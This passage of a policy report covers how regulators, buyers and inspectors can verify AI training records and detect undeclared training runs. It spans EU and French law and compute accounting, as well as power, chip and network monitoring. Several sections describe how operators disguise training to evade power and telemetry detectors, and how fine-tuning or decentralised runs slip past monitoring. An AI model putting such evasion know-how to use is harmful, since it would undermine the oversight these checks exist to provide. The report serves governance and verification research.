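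For now, the best check on a false summary may be the people who helped to train the model. Engineers and contractors can report to the AI Office through an inbox that lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission if they suspect its provider of breaking the rules. A hospital in the EU that built its own note-summarising system might count as such a business, though its complaint would achieve little if the group was not legally a provider. Private individuals have a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover model providers' duties.

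### The French presumption of use

A bill before the French parliament would change how courts handle civil cases over AI providers' use of copyrighted works when nobody can see the training data. Senator Laure Darcos and several colleagues introduced it in December 2025. The court would have to presume that a provider used a copyrighted work if some indication makes that use plausible, unless the provider proves otherwise. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) also applies the rule to cases already under way when the law takes effect.

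The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, reviewed the bill in March 2026 and found no constitutional obstacle. It said an indication could come, for example, from the system's replies, expert reports, scientific articles, the provider's own public statements, or facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. One indication can be enough. Maurel, who presented the bill to the Assembly's cultural affairs committee, gives the example of a developer known to have used pirate libraries. A model that recites long passages from a book would be another example.

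The presumption covers only whether the work was used, so the judge would still have to decide whether that use was illegal. AI companies rely on an EU copyright exception for text and data mining, which lets them copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception covers the training of chatbots, and Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027. If the court rules that it does, a publisher could prove that its work was used and still lose the case.

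Rights holders argue that their rights are worthless without evidence. They can opt out, but they cannot see whether a trainer respected their choice. The law professor Alexandra Bensamoun called the opt-out a "sweet dream". The EU's public summary does not help them much, since it lists domains and collections instead of individual works. Licensing deals hardly exist outside the press, where Maurel mentions OpenAI's 2024 agreement with *Le Monde* and Mistral's 2025 agreement with Agence France-Presse. Darcos told Public Sénat, a parliamentary broadcaster, that an artist who had to prove that their work was used was like David fighting Goliath. The bill's supporters hope that AI companies will buy licences to avoid such cases.

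The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the Assembly committee approved it without changes on 2 June. Members then filed 110 amendments before a debate planned for 11 June, which never took place (Bouhadjera 2026, *IA et droit d'auteur*). The committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*), but the next day the Assembly ran out of time at midnight before reaching the bill. It could return on 4 February 2027, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*. If the deputies change the text, it has to go back to the Senate, and little time remains before the presidential election.

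### Whether a trainer can prove it did not use a work

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, objects that nobody can prove that one work is absent from billions of words without exposing industrial secrets. He would prefer all AI providers that do business in Europe, including foreign ones, to pay a share of their turnover into a fund for European creators. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni considers non-use impossible to prove. He also expects opportunists to file weak claims in the hope of a settlement, because works in the same genre always resemble each other.

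A computer can routinely search billions of words for a particular passage, as long as the trainer has kept the data. The trainer does not have to show the data to the author, because, as the Conseil d'État points out, a court can appoint an expert to examine it under rules that protect trade secrets. Rudoni replies that if an expert can settle the matter, the claimant could request one and no presumption is necessary. But the presumption gives the trainer a reason to cooperate with the expert, since it would otherwise lose on that point. A trainer can also avoid much of the disclosure by using a confidential proof.

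Showing that the data set is complete is harder. A trainer could remove the disputed book from its files before the expert arrives. The expert would then need a commitment made before the training run, or a certificate like the one Training Witnesses produces, and even these can miss small additions. Mensch and Rudoni are largely right about models trained without such records, because a trainer that kept only its final weights could not rebut the presumption even if it had never used the work.

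That matters because indications can mislead. As the SpongeBob example showed, a model can produce a character that its makers kept out of the training data. Under a presumption, someone has to bear the consequences of such mistakes, and the bill assigns them to the provider, who chose which records to keep. That seems fair for future models, but less fair in pending cases, where the trainers had no warning that they would need a commitment.

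Two groups of amendments tried to soften the rule. Prisca Thevenot, a member of the Assembly, proposed requiring claimants to have several serious and consistent indications, but Maurel replied that this would make the proof too difficult again. Éric Bothorel wanted to reward documentation. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have spared any provider that met the AI Act's transparency duties, so a provider could have escaped the presumption by publishing a summary that named only its largest sources. *Amendement N°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026) would have applied the presumption only if several conditions were met, including that the provider had no documents showing it had excluded the work. This would have given trainers a direct reason to keep records, but claimants would also have had to show that their work resembled the declared or identifiable training data, which they usually cannot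 see. The committee rejected both.

In a resolution of March 2026, which has no legal force, the European Parliament proposed that a lack of full transparency should itself, under certain conditions, lead to a rebuttable presumption of use. A trainer could then face the presumption just for publishing nothing, whereas the French bill requires somebody to find an indication of use first.

France has already overridden trade secrecy in a law on payments from online platforms to news publishers, which the Senate gave final approval on the day the Darcos bill ran out of time. According to Clubic's *Droits voisins*, the media regulator ARCOM will be able to demand any document it needs to settle a payment dispute, and platforms will not be able to refuse by citing trade secrets. Platforms that withhold data can be fined up to 1% of worldwide turnover, and those that stall may have to pay for the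 regulator's experts. The documents go to a regulator rather than a competitor, which answers part of Mensch's objection.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also sets out how courts should treat a refusal. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or certain other damage can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence.

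Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the maker can still try to prove that it was not.

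Suppose a company sells the hospital a tool for summarising notes, and a patient is injured because a summary left out an allergy. If the training records are relevant to the fault, the patient could ask the court to order the company to disclose them. A company that refused would have to prove that the tool was not defective, and would probably fail. The hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive, which protects only individual people.

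The duty covers only evidence that the maker has at its disposal, so a company that destroyed its logs before any dispute, or never kept them, has nothing to disclose. This could reward poor record-keeping. The directive partly guards against this by letting the court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

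The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The hospital's group gave its weights away, so a patient probably could not sue the group under these rules. A company that built the free model into a product it sold would be liable for defects in the model. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer instead.

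### Conditions set by buyers, hosts and insurers

A buyer can demand records that no law requires, because the trainer is free to decline the sale. Public bodies have the most influence because they buy on a large scale. Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses for AI that require suppliers to provide technical documentation, but the clauses are voluntary and rely on the supplier's own documents. Stronger clauses would require a dated commitment for every new model, and a proof of training for uses such as releasing patients' records without review. Almost no current model would qualify, so buyers would have to announce these requirements well before applying them.

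Hosting sites could reach many more trainers. An anonymous user can upload a model to Hugging Face with only a model card, as burner22 did with *numbat*. The site could label models that come with a commitment, or show them first in its search results. Volunteers would then keep their audience, whereas a ban on models without a commitment might move uploads to less careful sites.

Cloud companies could add similar terms to their contracts. A provider could compare digests of the tested and deployed weights, as Chan and colleagues suggest, or require trainers to publish a commitment before any large run. Both are proposals, and neither would affect a trainer that owns its machines.

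Insurers have so far tended to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer could instead charge less to cover products whose trainers keep good records. To set that price, it would need evidence that well-documented models lead to fewer or smaller claims, which will take years to collect.

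Liu and Sharma have launched a voluntary reward, a public leaderboard for training runs that carry a certificate from Training Witnesses. They had mainly researchers in mind, who struggle to know which results to believe when a single conference receives 60,000 papers. A research team that joins can show that it did not secretly train on the test questions. The leaderboard appeals to people who want recognition for their methods, but gives other trainers little reason to join. If many comparable trainers did join, though, an assessor could learn more from the absence of the rest.

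### When a penalty changes the decision

A trainer who weighs only money will supply records if

*C* + *S* < *pF* + *qM*

where *C* is the cost of preparing the records, *S* is the expected loss from revealing secrets, *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* is its size, *q* is the chance of losing access to a market, and *M* is what that market is worth.

Suppose a company earns €10 million a year in profit from a hosted model in the EU, and the AI Office asks for its training records. Preparing them would cost €300,000, and the company expects to lose another €1 million if competitors learn its methods, so it puts the cost of complying at €1.3 million. If it refuses, it estimates a 20% chance of a €3 million fine, an expected cost of €600,000. Refusing is cheaper, so the company refuses.

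The chance of that fine would have to rise above 43% for the company to comply. If the company expected the full €15 million fine, a 9% chance would be enough. The risk of losing a market can also lead it to comply. If there is also a 10% chance that the AI Office will bar the model from the EU for a year, the expected cost of refusing rises by €1 million to €1.6 million, and the company complies.

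The trainer would comply even without the threat to its market if it could protect its secrets. Suppose a confidential check adds €200,000 to the cost of preparing the records but removes the €1 million loss. Complying then costs €500,000, which is less than the expected fine alone.

The calculation changes for a company that trained its model on stolen patient records. A truthful answer would expose it to, say, €20 million in damages. It could instead file a false statement, which costs €300,000 to prepare. Suppose discovery would cost it €25 million, and the chance of discovery is 2% if nobody checks the statement and 50% if the AI Office demands a checkable proof. For simplicity, assume a refusal does not lead to discovery.

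| Situation | Truthful records | Refusal | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, fine only | €1.3 million | **€0.6 million** | – |
| Clean model, fine and possible loss of market | **€1.3 million** | €1.6 million | – |
| The same, with a confidential check | **€0.5 million** | €1.6 million | – |
| Stolen data, statement accepted unchecked | €21.3 million | €1.6 million | **€0.8 million** |
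| Stolen data, checkable proof required | €21.3 million | **€1.6 million** | €12.8 million |

The cheapest choice in each row is in bold. The amounts are invented, and a real company would also consider its reputation and the risk of criminal charges. But across a wide range of amounts, moderate penalties persuade trainers with clean models to show their records, while trainers with something serious to hide still do not tell the truth. If the law accepts unchecked statements, those trainers lie, and an assessor cannot tell them from the honest ones. If it requires a proof that is hard to forge, they refuse, which warns the assessor. This is a strong argument for adding at least some checks to the AI Act's reporting duties, even if the AI Office checked only a few providers each year.

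### Trainers and copies beyond reach

An anonymous trainer who gives a model away has no sales to lose and cannot be fined until somebody identifies them. The terms *p*, *q* and *M* on the right-hand side of the formula are all close to zero, so even a cheap proof costs more than refusing. The AI Office could write to Hugging Face about an account like burner22, but the site may have only an email address.

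Authorities can order a host to remove a model, but that does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and sites like Pirate Face make those copies easy to share. A later penalty also cannot create records that the trainer never kept. Most of these measures therefore have to work before release, while the trainer still wants something from a cloud company, a host or a buyer.

After a model is released, a law can still apply to companies that build it into their products. The French bill originally covered only providers of AI systems, who may never have handled the training data. At the Conseil d'État's suggestion, it now covers model providers too. A company that did not train the model can bring the trainer into the case and pass the liability on, but not if the trainer is anonymous. Afnum, a French digital industry association, complains that the bill allows lawsuits against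 companies regardless of their role in collecting the data. That risk would also give a company a reason to ask for records before it builds on a model from a trainer it does not know.

A foreign trainer that wants to sell its model is easier to reach by law than an anonymous one. SGDL (2026), a French authors' society, stresses that the bill applies to everyone who markets generative AI in France, wherever they are based. A foreign company could leave the market instead of complying. Industry representatives have warned that some models may disappear from France, though Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they named none.

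### The burden on small and open developers

Preparing records, like producing a proof, has a fixed cost that is hardest on small developers. A large company's legal department can handle requests that would occupy a small team for months. Strict rules could therefore push small developers out of the market and leave it to the large companies whose secrecy the rules were meant to reduce.

The computing cost of recording grows with the size of the training run, so it is easier for small developers to bear than a fixed cost would be. At the highest overhead that Liu and Sharma measured, recording a run that uses €10,000 of computing time would add €1,900.

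These laws and proposals place different burdens on small and open developers. The AI Act lets small firms provide a shorter summary and exempts many open models from the technical documentation requirement. AB 2013 makes no exception for free models, but its questions are simple enough for a volunteer who knows the data to answer in a day or two. The French bill has no exception for small or open developers, and an unfounded claim could ruin one even if the developer won the case. Mensch's proposed levy would cost nothing for a volunteer with no turnover, but it wouldn't produce any records.

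Exemptions for open models make assessors' work harder, because the trainers they know least about often have the fewest duties. Removing the exemptions would not help much, because anonymous trainers could ignore the law and the burden would fall on volunteers who publish under their own names. A better rule would ask every trainer for a commitment before the training run, and require a full proof only when someone wants to use the model where a hidden fault could do serious harm. Whoever profits from that use could pay for the proof.

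The hospital can apply this to the group that trained the model by making adoption conditional on the repeated run it has offered to pay for. One hospital's business may not matter much to the group, but if many hospitals set the same condition through a shared purchasing body, the next group that trains a medical model would have a good reason to keep its records from the start.

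## Finding training that nobody declared

A regulator or a purchasing body can demand records only from trainers it knows about. The hospital's group published its model, so people know it exists. A trainer that keeps a model for its own use may never receive a request. Regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on trainers to report their own computing figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find runs that trainers left out.

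A large training run is hard to do without leaving physical traces, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a great deal of electricity. An assessor with enough authority, such as a government or an international inspectorate, can therefore look for signs of this computing instead of looking for the model. This requires less help from the trainer but more from chip makers, data-centre owners and states.

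### Declared runs, known clusters and unknown clusters

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work according to what the assessor already knows:

- **Declared uses.** The trainer has reported a run. The assessor checks that the report is true and that the run followed the rules.
- **Undeclared uses of known clusters.** A cluster is a group of chips that work together. The assessor knows where it is and checks that nobody used it for anything unreported.
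- **Unknown clusters.** The assessor looks for large groups of chips that nobody has reported, including groups spread over many places.

A trainer with something to hide will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. Suppose an assessor would catch 95% of false reports and 90% of undeclared runs on known clusters, but only 30% of runs on unknown clusters. The chance of catching a determined trainer is then about 30%, and better proofs of training would not raise it.

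The table lists the main methods for finding undeclared runs.

| Method | Who must cooperate in place of the trainer | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | The cloud provider | In everyday use for billing |
| Chips that log snapshots of weights | The chip maker, and the chips' owner during inspections | Design only |
| Tamper-proof processors that monitor AI chips | The chip maker, and the states that set the rules | Not ready for production |
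| Current probe on each chip | The data-centre owner | Tested on one chip |
| Power meter for a whole site | The data-centre owner | Meters exist; detection method tested only on simulated data |
| Record of all traffic in and out | The data-centre owner | Specification only |
| Register of chips | Chip makers, distributors and states | Proposal |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Employees, and the states that protect them | Common in other fields |

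If the trainer owns the data centre, relying on the owner's cooperation instead of the trainer's does not help unless the state can compel the owner to let inspectors in.

### Chips that log snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips keep evidence of what they compute. Built-in software would periodically save a snapshot of the chip's memory to long-term storage, including any part of a model's weights held there. Trainers would have to keep a training transcript for every model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask the trainer for the transcript matching each snapshot, and check that the declared training would have produced those weights. The trainer could submit digests to keep the weights and data secret.

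If a snapshot has no matching transcript, the inspectors have found a run that the trainer did not declare. The trainer could still refuse to explain the run, but could no longer pretend it never happened.

The sample can be small, for the same reason that replaying a few updates can expose a false transcript. If an undeclared run left snapshots on 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that held a snapshot.

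This works only if the chip's owner cannot switch off or falsify the log. Baker and colleagues found that chip security has a mixed record at best, and that individual researchers on small budgets have defeated protections from leading companies. A full fix can require new hardware, as with the memory attacks described earlier, and they estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

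*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip together with a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. The processor could certify that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount, and could block unlicensed runs. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the keys that sign these certificates. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

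### Compute accounting

An assessor can start sooner by comparing how much computing a cluster could have done with how much its owner can explain. This is called compute accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud provider could apply to each customer:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second has an effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilisation. The provider can take the hours from its bills and assume a typical utilisation.

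Suppose a cluster of 10,000 such chips runs for 30 days, or 720 hours. The owner declares a list of jobs. The assessor re-runs random parts of them and accepts that the jobs took 6.9 million chip-hours.

1. The cluster had 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours available.
2. The declared jobs leave 7.2 million − 6.9 million = 300,000 chip-hours unexplained.
3. At the effective speed, these could have performed 300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

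That is about 4% of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. An assessor who cares only about that threshold can be satisfied for the month, but if the same amount went missing every month, the total would pass the threshold within two years.

The missing hours are also enough to train a smaller model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 4.3 × 10²³ operations would be enough to train a model with 65 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They would also be enough to continue training an existing model with 405 billion weights on nearly 180 billion more tokens, which could change it considerably.

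A gap of this size does not show that anybody did either. It equals about 417 of the 10,000 chips standing idle all month, which broken machines and crashed jobs could explain. The assessor should ask which chips were idle and when, then compare the answer with those chips' power use.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. Suppose the assessor confirmed the number of operations in the declared jobs and used the speed above to convert them into 6.9 million chip-hours. If the chips ran 25% faster, the jobs took only 5.5 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.7 million unexplained instead of 300,000.

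Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a high speed. But if the assumed speed is 25% too high, an honest owner who used every available hour can account for only 80% of those hours. They propose estimating the best speed achievable in practice and, where necessary, helping owners reach it.

Cloud providers already collect most of the data for a rough version of this calculation. But their billing records do not cover chips that trainers own, and a customer may rent from several providers, each of which sees only its own part. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud.

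### Measuring power

Power measurements can show whether supposedly idle chips were working, and perhaps whether they were training a model. In each step of a large training run, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. The cycle repeats about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter serving a whole site. The meter must take at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the most effective concealment they tried, it caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale training, that concealment increased the computing needed for the same result by 93 to 267%.

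The false-alarm rate for a full day was 0.1%. An assessor monitoring 1,000 sites without hidden training would get about one false alarm a day if real sites behaved like the simulated ones. Other computing work that repeats in a similar cycle would cause more false alarms, because the meter detects the cycle, not training itself. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site with many chips, and they covered only training in which all the chips run in sync.

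A probe on a single chip gives much more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training and sometimes failed when an operator disguised the training in a new way. Kimpson instead recorded the permitted activities (answering prompts and sitting idle) and had software flag anything that looked different.

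The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways it had never seen. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large training run uses many chips at once, so an assessor could wait to investigate until many of them trigger alarms together.

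The check depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out the recording of an idle chip, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of idle time, so an assessor would notice the mistake. Recordings that contained training were more dangerous, because the software could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. The experiment used a small model with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

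Chips also report their own power use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a detector that uses these readings. According to Kimpson and colleagues, it identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised cases. The detector needs no extra equipment, but the assessor has to trust readings from a machine that the operator controls.

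### Recording a cluster's traffic

A trainer gains little from an undeclared run if it cannot get the results out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design for recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The network tap proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead records traffic between the machines inside.

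Every cable to the outside world would pass through a gateway device, which would compute digests of the data and send only the digests to the assessor. The owner would have to keep the original data. The assessor could later pick digests at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work accounts for that data. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

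The owner and the assessor do not have to trust the same processor. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the assessor, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving. The device also changes the features of each message that could carry hidden information, such as its exact timing.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers about a few months to build, using fairly cheap parts, but they have not built one. The design also requires guards or cameras to ensure that no data leaves by another route, and it does not directly prevent undeclared training inside the building.

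Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting traffic into and out of groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

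### Finding unknown clusters

These devices help only if assessors know where to install them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an assessor can count the chips at the factory and then follow them. A search for buildings could easily miss a large run divided among several ordinary-looking sites.

In the register Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, and small buyers could be exempt. The register would need chip makers, distributors and the states where the chips end up to cooperate. For chips already sold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and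 distributors. It also proposes using satellite and aerial images, which can show large data centres, and electricity data, which states may share more readily than other intelligence.

People who work on a secret training run may also report it. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably omit builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit the inspectors' office, so that a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. A small, loyal team could still keep a run secret, and Baker and colleagues expect large runs to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

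### What nuclear inspectors learned

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to learn to look for undeclared activity too. Until 1991, its inspectors mainly checked that a state's declared nuclear material was where it was supposed to be. Iraq passed these inspections, but after the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly.

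The agency had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but had not established that it was complete. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples, such as dust, that may reveal undeclared work. Tuwaitha's lesson for AI is that inspectors who have confirmed every declared job in a data centre still have to account for the rest of its chips.

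Measurements exposed North Korea's false declaration. In 1992 it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations, and American satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

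Although North Korea's refusal did not reveal how much plutonium it had, it was strong evidence of concealment, because the samples already contradicted the declaration and the state had a legal duty to cooperate. Few AI trainers who decline to provide a proof are in that position. An agreement on AI could create similar conditions if unexplained chip-hours triggered an inspection and refusing the inspection were itself a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards already allow inspectors to presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate.

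The comparison with nuclear material fails in one important respect, because weights are software. Inspectors who find a stock of plutonium can seal it and keep it from anyone else. But Shavit notes that people can copy a forbidden model's weights without leaving a trace and run them on ordinary graphics cards. Inspectors who discover a training run after it has finished may therefore be too late to contain the model, however good their evidence.

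Evidence of computing also disappears more easily. The IAEA could analyse North Korean samples years after the plutonium was separated, but a chip keeps no trace of last year's work unless somebody logged it. The IAEA has long used eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as methods improve. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspections cannot prevent violations indefinitely. Inspections can still give governments time to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

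### Training that these methods do not cover

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Much smaller runs can fall within the margin of error, as the 300,000 chip-hours did. Closer monitoring would cover many more universities and small firms, most of which do nothing dangerous.

**Fine-tuning downloaded weights.** Whoever released the weights has already done most of the computing. Training a public model with 70 billion weights on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 290 chip-hours at the speed in the example. That is 0.004% of the cluster's chip-hours in a month. Training a small LoRA module takes far less. The thousand steps in the earlier example would occupy one chip for about 25 seconds. So if the hospital's group had made its model this way, a regulator could not have found out from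 any meter or register. Only tests of the published model could reveal the alteration.

**Training spread over many sites.** *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run over the internet with open participation as of March 2026. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports about 20 participants, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. *Agora* (2026) describes a later public run, which finished in June with a model of 8 billion weights and used about a fifteenth as much computing.

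Ordinary internet connections are too slow for the usual way of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way. Participants in the Covenant run sent less data by training separately for 30 steps before sharing their changes, and by compressing those changes to less than a hundredth of their full size. If they split the work equally, each did computation equal to about 0.24% of the EU threshold, and the whole run used less than 5% of it.

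Both projects were public, and their software recorded which data each participant was assigned, so an assessor could ask the organisers for those records. But if nobody had announced the runs, an assessor monitoring individual sites would have seen only small jobs. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement might have to cover even fairly small data centres. A register of chips would still help, and so would whistleblowers, since a run with many participants has many people who could report it.

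**Chips outside any register.** Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his plan needs, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The number has grown quickly, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. A register that missed 0.25% of those would miss about 10,000 chips. Working together, that many chips as fast as those in the example could pass the EU threshold in a month.

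Old chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, provided the new ones are registered when they leave the factory. Shavit leaves out personal computers, although people can use them to run models and train small ones. Monitoring them would mean watching what private citizens do at home, which he considers unacceptable even if it would catch some dangerous training.
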